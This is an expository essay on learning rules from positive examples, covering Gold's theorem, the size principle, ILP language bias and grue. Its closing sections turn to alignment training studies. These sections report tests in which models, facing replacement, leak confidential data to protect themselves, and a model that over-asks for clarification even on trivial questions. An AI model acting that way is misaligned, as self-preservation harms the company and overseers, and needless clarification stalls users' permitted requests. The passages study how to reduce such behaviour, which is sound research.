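In 1967 E. Mark Gold worked out when positive examples are enough to learn a language. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the research that followed. A language here is a set of strings. The learner receives a text, an endless sequence of strings from the language, and guesses a language after each string. The strings may come in any order and may repeat, but every string of the language must appear eventually. The learner identifies the language in the limit if it settles on a correct guess after finitely many changes. It doesn't have to detect that it has settled. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner identifies every language in the class from every text for that language.

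Nothing in these definitions depends on strings, so they also apply to the objects a person takes. Suppose objects differ only in weight, and each weighs a whole number of grams. The possible rules are "take anything up to *n* grams", for every *n*, and "take anything at all". No learner can identify all of these rules. The proof, which Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives in general form, constructs a recording that defeats any given learner:

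1. Show objects of 1 gram until the learner guesses "up to 1 gram". It must do so eventually, because otherwise it would fail on a recording that continues like this forever.
2. Add objects of 2 grams until the learner guesses "up to 2 grams". The earlier objects fit this rule too, so the recording so far is a legitimate start for it.
3. Continue with 3 grams, 4 grams and so on.

The finished recording contains every weight, so it is a text for the rule "take anything at all". But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on it. A learner that can identify every weight limit therefore cannot also identify "take anything at all".

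The same argument works for any class that contains an infinite sequence of languages, each containing the previous one and more, together with their union. Every class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language meets this condition, including the class of regular languages, one of the simplest in computer science.

Counterexamples remove the obstacle. Johnson describes a learner that goes through a numbered list of languages and always guesses the first one that fits the data. If the data label every string as inside or outside the language, some string will eventually contradict each wrong language listed before the right one.

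Johnson points out that using absence as evidence doesn't help, because the theorem applies to every learner, whatever its strategy or memory. For example, a learner might lower its weight limit whenever 1,000 demonstrations pass without a heavy object. In the recording used in the proof, a heavier object then appears only after the learner has lowered its limit.

Johnson also argues that the theorem reveals little about how children learn. It requires success on every text, however strange, and allows unlimited time, whereas children learn from ordinary speech within a few years. If a learner has only *n* examples, it cannot reliably tell even two overlapping languages apart when all *n* belong to both. A child is very unlikely to hear such a sequence, but the robot's whole training set is like this, since every object the person took falls under all seven rules.

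### Tell-tale sets and the subset principle

In 1980 Dana Angluin characterized learnable classes of languages in terms of tell-tales. A tell-tale for a language *L* is a finite set *T* of its members such that no language in the class both contains *T* and is a proper subset of *L*. Once the learner has seen all of *T*, it can guess *L* without the risk that a smaller language in the class is the right one. Every learnable class has a tell-tale for each of its languages. Conversely, a class is learnable if a program can list the members of each tell-tale, even if the program never indicates that the list is complete. The learner then guesses the first language that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale members listed so far are all among those examples.

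"Take anything at all" has no tell-tale among the weight rules. Any finite set of objects has a heaviest member, of *n* grams say, and "up to *n* grams" covers the whole set while being narrower. The robot's seven rules all have one:

| Rule | A tell-tale |
|---|---|
| `coin` | a coin that is neither yellow nor rightmost |
| `coin, yellow` | a yellow coin that is not rightmost |
| `coin, yellow, rightmost` | a yellow coin at the right-hand end |

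The other four rules follow the same pattern. Like any finite class, this one is easy to learn by Gold's standard. The robot fails because its recordings leave out most kinds of coin, so they are not a text for the coin rule. They contain a tell-tale only for the three-condition rule.

The subset principle is to guess the smallest language that fits the examples. The least general generalization does this for rules that are single conjunctions. Lange and colleagues describe a learnable class for which no learner can follow the principle. For each computer program, the class contains one infinite language and, if the program halts, some finite subsets of that language, whose size depends on how long the program runs. A learner that never guessed too broadly would in effect determine which programs halt. No algorithm can do that, so a successful learner for this class must sometimes guess too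 broadly and correct itself later.

Learnability can also depend on small details of the rule language. Angluin studied patterns in which a part of a string may repeat. The class is learnable if the part must occur at least once, because any given string then fits only finitely many patterns. Allowing the part to be absent makes the class unlearnable for alphabets of two or more symbols.

These results also apply to the person who wants both coins and keys. If each example falls under only finitely many of the basic rules, a learner can identify any combination of up to *k* rules, for a fixed *k*. Without a limit on the number of rules, the learner can fail. Suppose the basic rules are "take everything" and, for each of infinitely many objects, "take exactly this object". Combinations of these rules include every finite set of objects and the set of all objects, so by Gold's theorem no learner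 can identify every combination without counterexamples.

### Weighing rules by their size

Muggleton (1996), in *Learning from Positive Data*, relaxed Gold's criterion by requiring low expected error instead of exact identification. He noted that the most general rule that fits positive examples, "everything is positive", is short, while the most specific, "only these examples are positive", is long. Bayes' theorem gives a way to balance a rule's length against its generality.

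Suppose a rule *h* covers |*h*| equally common cases, and each demonstration is a random draw from them. The probability of any particular demonstration is then 1/|*h*|, and for *n* independent demonstrations

P(*h* | demonstrations) ∝ P(*h*) · (1/|*h*|)ⁿ.

P(*h*) is the prior, the rule's probability before any demonstration, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each demonstration that fits two rules raises the probability of the one that covers fewer cases relative to the broader one. Psychologists call this the size principle.

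The second factor depends on where the examples come from. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, distinguish two assumptions. Under strong sampling, the examples are drawn from the cases the rule covers, as in the formula. Under weak sampling, they arise independently of the rule and happen to fall under it. The data are then equally likely under every consistent rule, so the ratio between two such rules stays at its prior value.

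In the robot example, suppose that each condition takes 3 bits to encode and that each bit halves a rule's prior probability. The three-condition rule has two more conditions than the coin rule, so the coin rule starts out 2⁶ = 64 times as probable. Suppose also that the eight kinds of object are equally common. The coin rule covers four kinds and the three-condition rule covers one, so under strong sampling each demonstration is four times as probable if the three-condition rule is correct. The odds in favour of the coin rule therefore fall from 64 to 16 after one demonstration, to 4 after two, and to 1 after three. After four, the three-condition rule is four times as probable as the coin rule.

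The same calculation for all seven rules gives these probabilities:

| Demonstrations | Coin rule | Three-condition rule | Robot should take a yellow coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 1 | 26% | 1.6% | 59% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 43% |
| 4 | 8% | 31% | 31% |
| 6 | 1% | 70% | 11% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 98% | 0.8% |

The last column gives the total probability of the three rules that take the coin. Under weak sampling, the first row remains correct after any number of demonstrations.

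The rightmost rule has the same probability as the coin rule in every row, because the two are equally long and equally broad. When the size principle makes the robot less likely to take the stone, it also makes the robot less likely to take left-hand coins. It can separate the intended coin rule from the spurious rightmost rule only if one of the features is rarer, and it then favours the rule with the rarer feature, whichever rule the person meant. If one object in 20 is a coin and one in five is rightmost, each demonstration favours the coin rule by 4 to 1. If half of all objects are coins, each demonstration favours the rightmost rule by 2.5 to 1, and five demonstrations favour it by almost 100 to 1.

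Muggleton proved that a learner using this trade-off has an expected error of at most (2.33 + 2 ln *m*)/*m* after *m* positive examples. With a mix of positive and negative examples, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln *m*)/*m*. For 100 examples, the bounds are 11.5% and 10.7%, so learning without negatives raises the bound only slightly. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from the target rule's cases, that the learner knows how common each case is, and that no target covers more than half of all cases. The bound applies to error on the same mix of cases that supplied the examples. If left-hand coins have probability zero in that mix, a rule can be wrong about all of them without increasing its measured error.

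Muggleton tested the method in his inductive logic programming system Progol4.2 on animal classification, illegal chess positions and a small English grammar. Learning from positive examples alone was about as accurate as learning from a mix of positive and negative examples. It required fewer examples for animals and grammar, but more for chess.

Progol4.2 uses the positive examples to estimate how common different cases are. A learner that did this with the robot's demonstrations would conclude that all objects are yellow coins at the right-hand end. The seven rules would then seem equally broad, so the size principle would have no effect.

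### A learner based on message length

Sharma and colleagues build a similar trade-off into an ILP system that also tolerates errors in the data. They use minimum message length (MML), which scores a rule by the length of a two-part message that encodes first the rule and then the examples, assuming the rule is true. An item with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so the most probable explanation has the shortest message.

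In their worked example, the learner has to find a property of the digits 0 to 9. The numbers 2 and 5 have it, and 3 does not. The candidate rule is "the number is prime", which is wrong about 3. Its message has these costs:

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The rule itself | 2.0 |
| How reliable the rule is for covered and for uncovered cases | 6.5 |
| How many of the examples the rule covers | 3.6 |
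| Which three of the four primes are the examples | 2.0 |
| Which of the three are positive | 3.4 |
| **Total** | **17.5** |

Counting the bits needed to state which covered cases are the examples has the same effect as the size principle. When a rule covers many more cases than there are examples, doubling its coverage adds about one bit per example.

This cost matters most when there are no negative examples. Sharma and colleagues compare their method with an existing minimum description length (MDL) cost, which adds a rule's errors to its number of literals. If all the examples are positive, the rule "everything is positive" makes no errors and is as short as a rule can be, so it has the lowest MDL cost. Under MML, the same rule has a high cost because it covers every possible case. Picking out 20 examples from 1,000 possible cases takes about 138 bits, while picking them out of the 40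 cases covered by a narrower rule takes about 37.

The tests included logic puzzles, the eastbound trains problem and drug data. Accuracy was the average of the accuracies on positive and negative test cases, so a rule that accepts everything scores 50%. With only positive training examples, MML was more accurate than the MDL cost by an average of 9.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7). On individual tasks, the difference ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 50. With only negative examples, the average gain was 25.9 points.

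The advantage disappeared when the data were less lopsided. There was no significant difference on the 30 standard tasks, most of which have balanced or fairly large datasets, or when the researchers added noise to the labels. The MML learner also lacks the existing MDL system's guarantee of finding an optimal rule, and the user has to state in advance how reliable rules are likely to be.

The prior in this system lets common predicates be stated in fewer bits, which helped significantly when the learner had a single example but not when it had more. A calculation for the robot gives a possible reason. Suppose `rightmost` is true of four times as many objects as `coin`. The rightmost rule then takes 2 fewer bits to state, but each demonstration takes about 2 more bits to encode under it, because it covers four times as many cases. The two rules tie after one demonstration, and the coin rule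 is favored from the second one on.

These results don't show that MML would work with confounded features. Removing the negative examples from a standard dataset leaves its positive examples as varied as before, whereas the robot's positive examples are all of one kind.

### Which sampling assumption fits demonstrations

Strong sampling can describe real recordings. Suppose objects pass a person on a conveyor belt, and a camera saves a clip each time the person takes one. Every clip shows an object the person's rule covers. If brown coins often pass but none appears in a hundred clips, the person probably doesn't want brown coins.

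The inference depends on brown coins having passed. A rule's size should count only the cases it covers that could have come up during recording. On the robot's table, every coin was yellow and at the right-hand end before the person touched anything, so the coin rule and the three-condition rule cover the same objects among those that could have come up. The correct factor is therefore 1 to 1, and a learner that uses 4 to 1 will wrongly conclude that the person avoids other coins.

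But if the person arranged the table to teach the robot, a series of right-hand coins is some evidence that position matters, because a teacher who just wants coins and can place them anywhere has good reason to vary their position. Strong sampling therefore suits deliberate lessons better than recordings of ordinary work. Even a teacher may overlook a feature, though, as when someone who always puts the coin down with their right hand never notices where it lands.

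Weak sampling is built into behaviour cloning. The loss includes the probability of each action given the situation, but not the probability of the situation itself, so the absence of demonstrations with a coin on the left does not lower any rule's loss.

Navarro and colleagues treat the two assumptions as ends of a scale. If a share θ of the examples comes from strong sampling, the probability of an example under a rule that covers it is

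(1 − θ)/|*X*| + θ/|*h*|,

where |*X*| is the number of possible cases. For the robot, with eight kinds of object, each demonstration then favours the three-condition rule over the coin rule by (1 + 7θ)/(1 + θ) to 1. At θ = 0.2 the factor is 2, and the two rules tie after six demonstrations instead of three. Even at θ = 0.01, the three-condition rule takes the lead after 73. A small amount of strong sampling is enough to reverse the prior's preference if the demonstrations are independent.

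Demonstrations often aren't independent samples. Navarro and colleagues imagine somebody learning how strong beer is from four glasses, all between 4.5% and 4.6% alcohol. Two are the same brand and all are Australian, so they provide less evidence than four independent samples would, and a Belgian beer at 8.5% should not be very surprising. If the robot's scenes all share one arrangement of the table and so count as a single observation about position, the coin rule stays ahead by 16 to 1.

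People don't consistently make either assumption. In two experiments by Navarro and colleagues, most participants generalized as if they assumed a mixture of the two, but the mixture varied widely between individuals and with the pattern of the data. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently. A teacher who expects the robot to notice what a lesson leaves out may therefore be relying on an inference that people make only some of the time.

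### When an action not taken is a counterexample

Demonstrations do contain some negative evidence, because the person could usually have acted differently. If the task was to take every suitable object, anything they left is a counterexample. If they could take only one, some of the objects they left may also have been suitable, so treating them as negative examples is only an approximation, as in Silver and colleagues' grid games.

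A learner can allow for this with probabilities. If a rule covers *m* objects in a scene and the person takes one of them at random, the rule gives that choice a probability of 1/*m*. On a table with three objects, one of them a coin, "take anything" gives the choice of the coin a probability of 1/3 and the coin rule gives it 1. After ten such scenes, the person's choices are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as probable under the coin rule as under "take anything". The learner has then effectively rejected "take anything" without treating any object as forbidden.

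Suppose the table has two coins on it, a yellow one at the right-hand end and a brown one on the left, and the person takes the yellow one. If the task was to take every suitable object, this one scene rules out the coin rule. If the task was to take one object, the scene favors the three-condition rule over the coin rule by only 2 to 1. Since the prior favors the coin rule by 64 to 1, it would take six such scenes to make the two rules equally probable. On the robot's table this method makes no difference, because each of the seven rules covers exactly one object in every scene.

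People also leave objects behind for reasons unrelated to the rule. An object may be out of reach or hidden behind another, or the recording may stop before the person gets to it. A learner that treats every untaken object as a refusal will learn these accidents as part of the rule.

The number of untaken objects can mislead a learner too. McCreath and Sharma (1997) observe in *ILP with Noise and Fixed Example Size* that many ILP systems implicitly rely on the proportion of positive examples matching the share of all cases that the rule covers. They designed their system, Lime, to work without this assumption. In demonstrations, the proportion often depends on how the scenes were set up. For example, a table with one coin and nine stones gives one positive example in ten, however common coins are elsewhere.

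This evidence covers only situations that occurred. A person can pass over an action only when it is possible, and nobody in these recordings had the chance to pass over a left-hand coin.

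## Vocabulary and background knowledge

The recordings don't determine what the robot should do with a coin on the left, so the answer has to come from what the robot had before the first demonstration. This includes its language bias (the predicates it may use and the ways it may combine them) and any general knowledge its designers gave it.

### Mode declarations and metarules

Designers of ILP systems usually write the language bias by hand. The most popular method, according to Cropper and Dumančić, is the mode declaration, which states which predicates may appear in a rule, how often, and with what types of argument. For the robot, four lines are enough:

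`modeh(1, pick(+object)).`

`modeb(1, coin(+object)).`

`modeb(1, yellow(+object)).`

`modeb(1, rightmost(+object)).`

`modeh` describes the head of a rule and `modeb` the body. The number limits how often a rule may use the predicate. A plus sign marks an input, which must be a variable that already occurs in the rule. A minus sign would mark an output, which can be a new variable, and `#` would mark a place for a constant such as *a*. These four lines allow the seven rules that fit the demonstrations, as well as `pick(X).`, which takes everything.

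The types also exclude some rules. Suppose `head` and `tail` each take a list, and `head` returns its first character while `tail` returns the rest. The rule `target(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B).` finds the second character. The types exclude `target(A,B) :- head(A,C), tail(C,B).` because C is a character and `tail` takes a list.

A metarule is a template for whole rules. The chain metarule is

`P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).`

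where P, Q and R stand for predicates that the learner has to fill in. With `grandparent` for P and `parent` for both Q and R, it says that A is B's grandparent if A is the parent of some C who is B's parent.

The choice of template can change what the robot does. If its only metarule is `P(A) :- Q(A).`, the robot can express only the three rules with a single condition, and under two of them it takes the yellow coin on the left. If it can express all seven rules, it takes the coin under only three. A robot that follows the majority of the fitting rules therefore takes the coin in the first case and leaves it in the second, even though the demonstrations are the same.

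Recursion can matter even more. Suppose a learner has to work out how to find the last letter of a word from the examples "machine", "learning" and "algorithm". If a rule may refer to itself, it can keep removing the first letter until one is left, which works for words of any length. Without recursion, the learner can fit the examples with separate rules for words of seven, eight and nine letters, but these give no answer for a word of ten.

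### Removing the word "coin"

Now suppose the designer forgets to declare `coin`, and a yellow coin and a yellow stone each sit at the right-hand end of their own table. The robot describes the two objects identically, so any rule built from `yellow` and `rightmost`, even with "or" and "not", selects both or neither. The intended rule selects only the coin, so the robot cannot express it, however many demonstrations it sees.

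What happens instead depends on the recordings and on the learner:

- With the original recordings, three rules still fit perfectly, and the robot has no sign that anything is missing.
- If the person takes a brown coin from the left and leaves a brown stone lying next to it, no rule fits. The user then knows that the vocabulary is too small, though not which word it lacks.
- A learner that computes the least general generalization from positive examples loses both conditions when it sees the brown coin. It ends up with `pick(X).` and takes everything.
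- A learner that tolerates errors settles for the best substitute. If half of all objects are coins, and 80% of coins but only 10% of other objects are yellow, the rule "take yellow things" is wrong about 15% of objects. More demonstrations measure this error more precisely without reducing it.

A declaration with `#` would let the robot refer to individual objects by name. It could then list every coin it had seen, but the list would not cover any new coin.

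### Inventing predicates

Most ILP systems can use only the predicates their users provide. Predicate invention partly removes this limit by letting the learner introduce a new predicate and learn a definition for it. Cropper and Dumančić use the example of a cipher that turns "cat" into "dbu". From a few pairs of words, a system can learn two rules. The first is

`decrypt(A,B) :- map(A,B,inv).`

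where `map` applies the predicate `inv` to every letter of a word. The second rule defines `inv`, which the system invented. It turns a letter into a number, subtracts one and turns the result back into a letter. Nobody had supplied the idea of going one letter back in the alphabet, but the user had supplied each of these three steps.

The same condition applies to the robot. If its vocabulary includes `round` and `metal`, and only coins are both, it can invent a predicate that means "round and metal" and reuse it in later tasks. If it has only `yellow` and `rightmost`, any predicate it defines from them still won't distinguish the yellow coin from the yellow stone, so someone has to give it another predicate, and perhaps another sensor.

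### Choosing the vocabulary automatically

Declaring every predicate that might be useful has a cost too. A bound that Blumer and colleagues published in 1987, which Cropper and Dumančić cite, makes the trade-off precise. If a learner has |*H*| possible rules, one of them is correct, and it picks any rule that fits *m* independent examples, then with probability 1 − δ the rule's error is at most

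(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

To be 95% confident that its error is below 10%, a learner needs 51 examples with three features (eight conjunctions) and 100 examples with ten features (1,024 conjunctions). Like Muggleton's bound for learning from positive examples, this bound applies only to new cases from the same source as the examples.

Designers could save effort if a program chose the language bias. In *Learning Logic Programs By Discovering Where Not to Search*, Cropper and Hocquette (2023) call automating this choice a grand challenge and solve part of it. Their system examines the background knowledge before it sees any examples. For example, if no number in the background knowledge is both odd and even, the system discards every rule that requires a number to be both. They prove that discarding these rules never removes an optimal solution, and doing so cut learning times by up to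 97%.

The method discards only rules that could never apply to the given facts, so it cannot choose between `coin` and `rightmost`. It can also treat a coincidence as a general law. If no recorded object is both grey and a coin, the system discards all rules about grey coins. This doesn't affect the recorded scenes, but grey coins may appear in later ones.

Language models can also write the vocabulary. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2026) describes a system in which one model reads sample texts and proposes predicates and modes, another criticizes the proposal, and a third translates the texts into logical facts. An ILP solver then learns rules from those facts. The paper tests the system on two tasks, judging whether shoes suit a business occasion and finding hidden rules about arrangements of coloured pieces. With 100 examples and 10%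 of the training labels wrong, its average accuracy was 82–85%, depending on the language model, compared with 63–79% for two methods in which a language model wrote the hypotheses itself.

The new system was the most accurate with every language model on the task with pieces, where the rules involve relations such as one piece touching another. On the shoes it reached about 88%, ahead of one rival method (52–83%) but behind the other (95–98%). The researchers had also generated the texts from logical facts, so a suitable vocabulary was certain to exist. If the robot used this approach, the language model would determine whether the vocabulary included a predicate for an object's position.

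### Generalizing from a single case

Besides supplying vocabulary, background knowledge can affect which generalizations a learner makes. Stuart Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, describes a traveller who meets her first Italian. She concludes from hearing him speak Italian that all Italians do, but doesn't conclude from learning his name, Giuseppe, that all Italians have that name. Both conclusions would rest on one positive example and no counterexamples, so the difference has to come from what she already knows about countries, languages and names.

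Russell calls this kind of knowledge a higher-level regularity. One type, which he calls a determination, states that one property fixes another. In the notation used for the robot, "nationality determines language" becomes

`language(X,Z) :- nationality(X,W), nationality(Y,W), language(Y,Z).`

If X and Y both have nationality W and Y speaks language Z, then X speaks Z too. Setting Y to Giuseppe, W to Italian and Z to the Italian language gives "X speaks Italian if X is Italian", a general rule deduced from this determination and one example. The example adds information because the determination alone doesn't specify which language Italians speak.

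A regularity supports a new rule only if there is independent evidence for the regularity. Russell therefore requires that the regularity also hold in cases the new rule doesn't cover, such as French people speaking French.

The robot could use the same kind of knowledge. Suppose it knows that what kind of thing an object is determines whether the person takes it:

`choice(X,C) :- kind(X,K), kind(Y,K), choice(Y,C).`

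If the robot believes that the kind of object determines the choice, a single demonstration with a coin implies that the person takes all coins, wherever they lie. If it believes that position determines the choice, the same demonstration implies that the person takes whatever is at the right-hand end. The recordings of coins can't show which belief is correct, but recordings of other tasks might. If the person has previously picked out cups, batteries and keys from all over the table, those recordings support the first belief and contradict the second.

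Regularities often have exceptions. People of one nationality usually share a language, but Belgium has three official languages, so meeting one Belgian doesn't reveal what the others speak. For less certain cases, Russell proposes an extended determination, under which generalizations of a certain type succeed after *n* agreeing examples. Sapphires, rubies and amethysts support it for the colours of jewels. Diamonds don't count against it, because *n* diamonds are unlikely to all have the same colour. Russell leaves open how much support a regularity with exceptions should give.

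### Grue

A learner that prefers simple rules still needs such knowledge, as Nelson Goodman's best-known example, which Russell discusses, shows. Something is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before tomorrow, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before tomorrow. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds that people first examine from tomorrow on.

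Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a language starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Suppose we also define "bleen" to mean blue if observed before tomorrow and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before tomorrow and bleen otherwise, which also mentions a date.

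The robot's rules can be rearranged in the same way. Leave colour aside, and call an object matched if it is both a coin and rightmost or if it is neither. Give one robot the predicates `coin` and `matched`, and another the predicates `rightmost` and `matched`. If negation is allowed, each robot can define the predicate it lacks, so both can express exactly the same rules. In the first robot's language, the coin rule has one condition, while the rightmost rule takes four:

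`pick(X) :- coin(X), matched(X).`

`pick(X) :- not coin(X), not matched(X).`

The reverse is true in the second robot's language. Every object in the recordings is matched, so a rule using `matched` alone would take everything, which does not fit the demonstrations. Both robots see the same demonstrations and choose the shortest rule that fits them, but the first learns to take coins and the second learns to take the stone.

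Goodman's own answer was that people trust predicates that have a record of successful generalizations, a property he called entrenchment. Russell adds that familiar words are likely to have such a record because a language tends to keep words that help its speakers predict things. He also notes that earlier versions of "grue" have failed. A version with a switching date in the past would have led people to expect blue emeralds after that date, and none appeared. But he doesn't think "grue" is defective in itself. He imagines a weevil that lives only on treasury bonds with a fixed maturity date, and says such properties would be perfectly natural for it.

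Entrenchment gives the robot a reason to distrust `matched` but not to prefer `coin` to `rightmost`, because both are ordinary words that people have long used successfully.

### How much the choice of language can matter

Computer scientists have a theorem that seems to limit this problem. Let *K*_U(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data *x* on a universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate any other computer. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

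|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof starts with the shortest program for *x* on V. Putting an interpreter for V's language, written for U, in front of it gives a program for *x* that runs on U, so *K*_U(*x*) exceeds *K*_V(*x*) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

If the shortest program for some data has a million bits and the longer interpreter has 10,000, switching computers changes the program's length by at most 1%. For rules of about 10 bits, a constant of 10,000 bits can reverse any ranking. For this reason, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a chapter on the theory of universal prediction, warns that the constant is not harmless. For any fixed data, one can choose two computers that make the difference between the two program lengths arbitrarily large.

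With 3 bits per condition, as in the earlier calculations, and ignoring the bits needed for "not", the coin rule takes 3 bits in the first robot's language and 12 in the second's. If each bit halves a rule's prior probability, the coin rule is 512 times as probable as the rightmost rule for the first robot and 1/512 as probable for the second. If later demonstrations each favoured the coin rule by 4 to 1, the second robot would prefer it after five of them. But the original recordings fit both rules equally well, so more recordings like them would not reduce the 9-bit difference between the rules at all.

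Sterkenburg also raises a more basic objection to simplicity as a guide. Any predictor corresponds to a code like the one in minimum message length, where more probable data take fewer bits. Every predictor, including the robot that takes the stone, therefore has some simplicity bias as measured by its own code. Unless someone specifies which codes are acceptable, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses doesn't rule out any predictor.

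In reply, one can fix the code before seeing the data. The claim that a learner prefers rules that a standard compression program makes short could then be false, and it is false of many possible learners. Sterkenburg mentions experiments by Mingard and colleagues on simplicity bias in neural networks, in which several measures of complexity gave similar results. This agreement suggests that the finding doesn't depend on one odd choice of code. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for treating one universal computer as the most natural, but he suspects that they would really be arguments for a particular inductive bias.

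The reply gives "simple" a definite meaning, but whether the simplest rule is the intended one depends on whether the code suits the task. Even agreement among all ordinary languages would not help the robot, since they have short expressions for both "coin" and "the one on the right".

### Documents that steer a language model

Researchers can use language models to test directly how much earlier information affects what a learner takes from demonstrations. Developers first train a model to predict general text (pretraining) and later fine-tune it on example conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Anthropic, May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues add a stage between the two, in which they train the model on synthetic documents about its model spec, a description of how it should behave and why. They add this stage because demonstrations alone may not determine the intended generalization.

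In the researchers' simplest experiment, the demonstrations are conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one Llama 3.1-8B model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese conversations.

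The two models generalized differently. The first preferred cheaper items in areas the fine-tuning had not covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had the documents and general instruction training but no cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The results are averages over four training runs.

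The pro-America part of the published *Model Spec Midtraining* document collection contains 6,400 texts, such as product reviews, podcast transcripts and internal test reports. They explicitly describe an assistant called Llama that judges a cheese by whether it represents American identity and supports American industry. They also cover which cheeses Llama likes and dislikes, so the fine-tuning illustrated a rule already stated in the model's training documents. Applying the value to subjects other than cheese was new.

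A second experiment tested for agentic misalignment, where a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning used only short conversations in which the model followed the spec. The comparison method, based on deliberative alignment, used conversations that also included written reasoning.

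| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Combining the documents with fine-tuning worked much better than using either alone. The documents also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of data.

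The advantage may shrink with more training. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up when the researchers increased the fine-tuning data to as many as 80,000 examples. Both methods came close to zero harmful actions, so the test could no longer distinguish them. The test's format was new to the models, but the spec had already covered its subject, self-preservation.

The order of training differed between the experiments too. In a discussion of the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the documents normally come before the model has learned which assistant it is. The Qwen models had already gone through instruction training, because the team wanted to know whether the method works on finished models. A commenter worried that a model that already understands its situation might learn from such documents only what its developers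 want to see.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a spec. They started from five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed subrules of equal length. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour, but explanations worked better at stopping a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

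### When documents had little effect

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result with a different kind of document. The texts came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced those models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but persisted after later training.

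OpenAI used three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the aligned action, another on the same number in which they choose the misaligned one, and the third on neither set. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the models scored in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually got similar results, though the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better on one test of concern for human well-being. In tests where they acted as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

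| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | how this particular model should behave, and why | stories and articles about AI systems making good or bad choices |
| Amount | 41 million tokens (agent tests) | about 340 million tokens |
| Next stage | conversations showing the intended behaviour | reasoning tasks without safety training |

The last row probably matters most. In the cheese experiment, the documents affected how the models interpreted later demonstrations. OpenAI's models received no later demonstrations of aligned behaviour, so the documents had to change behaviour by themselves. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone were much less effective, so the two results are compatible. But because the experiments also differed in models, tests and type of document, they don't isolate the cause. OpenAI mentions documents about a model's own spec as an option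 it had not tried. Nobody has shown that the effect Li and colleagues found would persist after as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI's models went through.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* followed the method of Li and colleagues with a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash. The synthetic documents helped on most but not all of the safety tests, and they often added to the effect of fine-tuning. The team went weeks without a positive result, and early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities.

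One of its failures is an example of a model learning a spurious rule from reasonable demonstrations. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so it wrote examples of the model doing so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?", because the examples fitted both "ask if the question is unclear" and "always ask". Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with such problems.

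### How far the comparison with ILP goes

The cheese documents worked much like Russell's determinations. They connected particular preferences to a general value, so that demonstrations about cheese could support conclusions about fashion or politics. Both connections need examples. The traveller can't use "Nationality determines language" to infer what language Italians speak until meeting one, and the documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations.

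The comparison with vocabulary is less exact. An ILP system cannot express the intended rule without `coin` or a way to define it. But Llama 3.1's pretraining had covered both affordability and American culture, and either model could have learned either value. The documents made one generalization more likely without making the other impossible, so their effect was closer to a preference bias than to a language bias.

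*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) offers a better parallel to vocabulary. The researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the preceding examples. They trained some networks on both tasks equally often throughout, and others mostly on one task at first. They then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task and continue with the other. Networks that had started with mostly one task refused only the intended task, while the others often refused both early in the fine-tuning.

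The difference came from the networks' internal structure. When the researchers disabled one component in the first group, accuracy fell to 2% on one task and stayed at 99% on the other. In the balanced group, disabling the same component lowered accuracy on both tasks. A network with separate parts for the two tasks can learn to refuse only one of them, much as a learner with separate words for two things can write a rule that mentions only one. The balanced networks still distinguished the tasks to some extent, since they could perform both.

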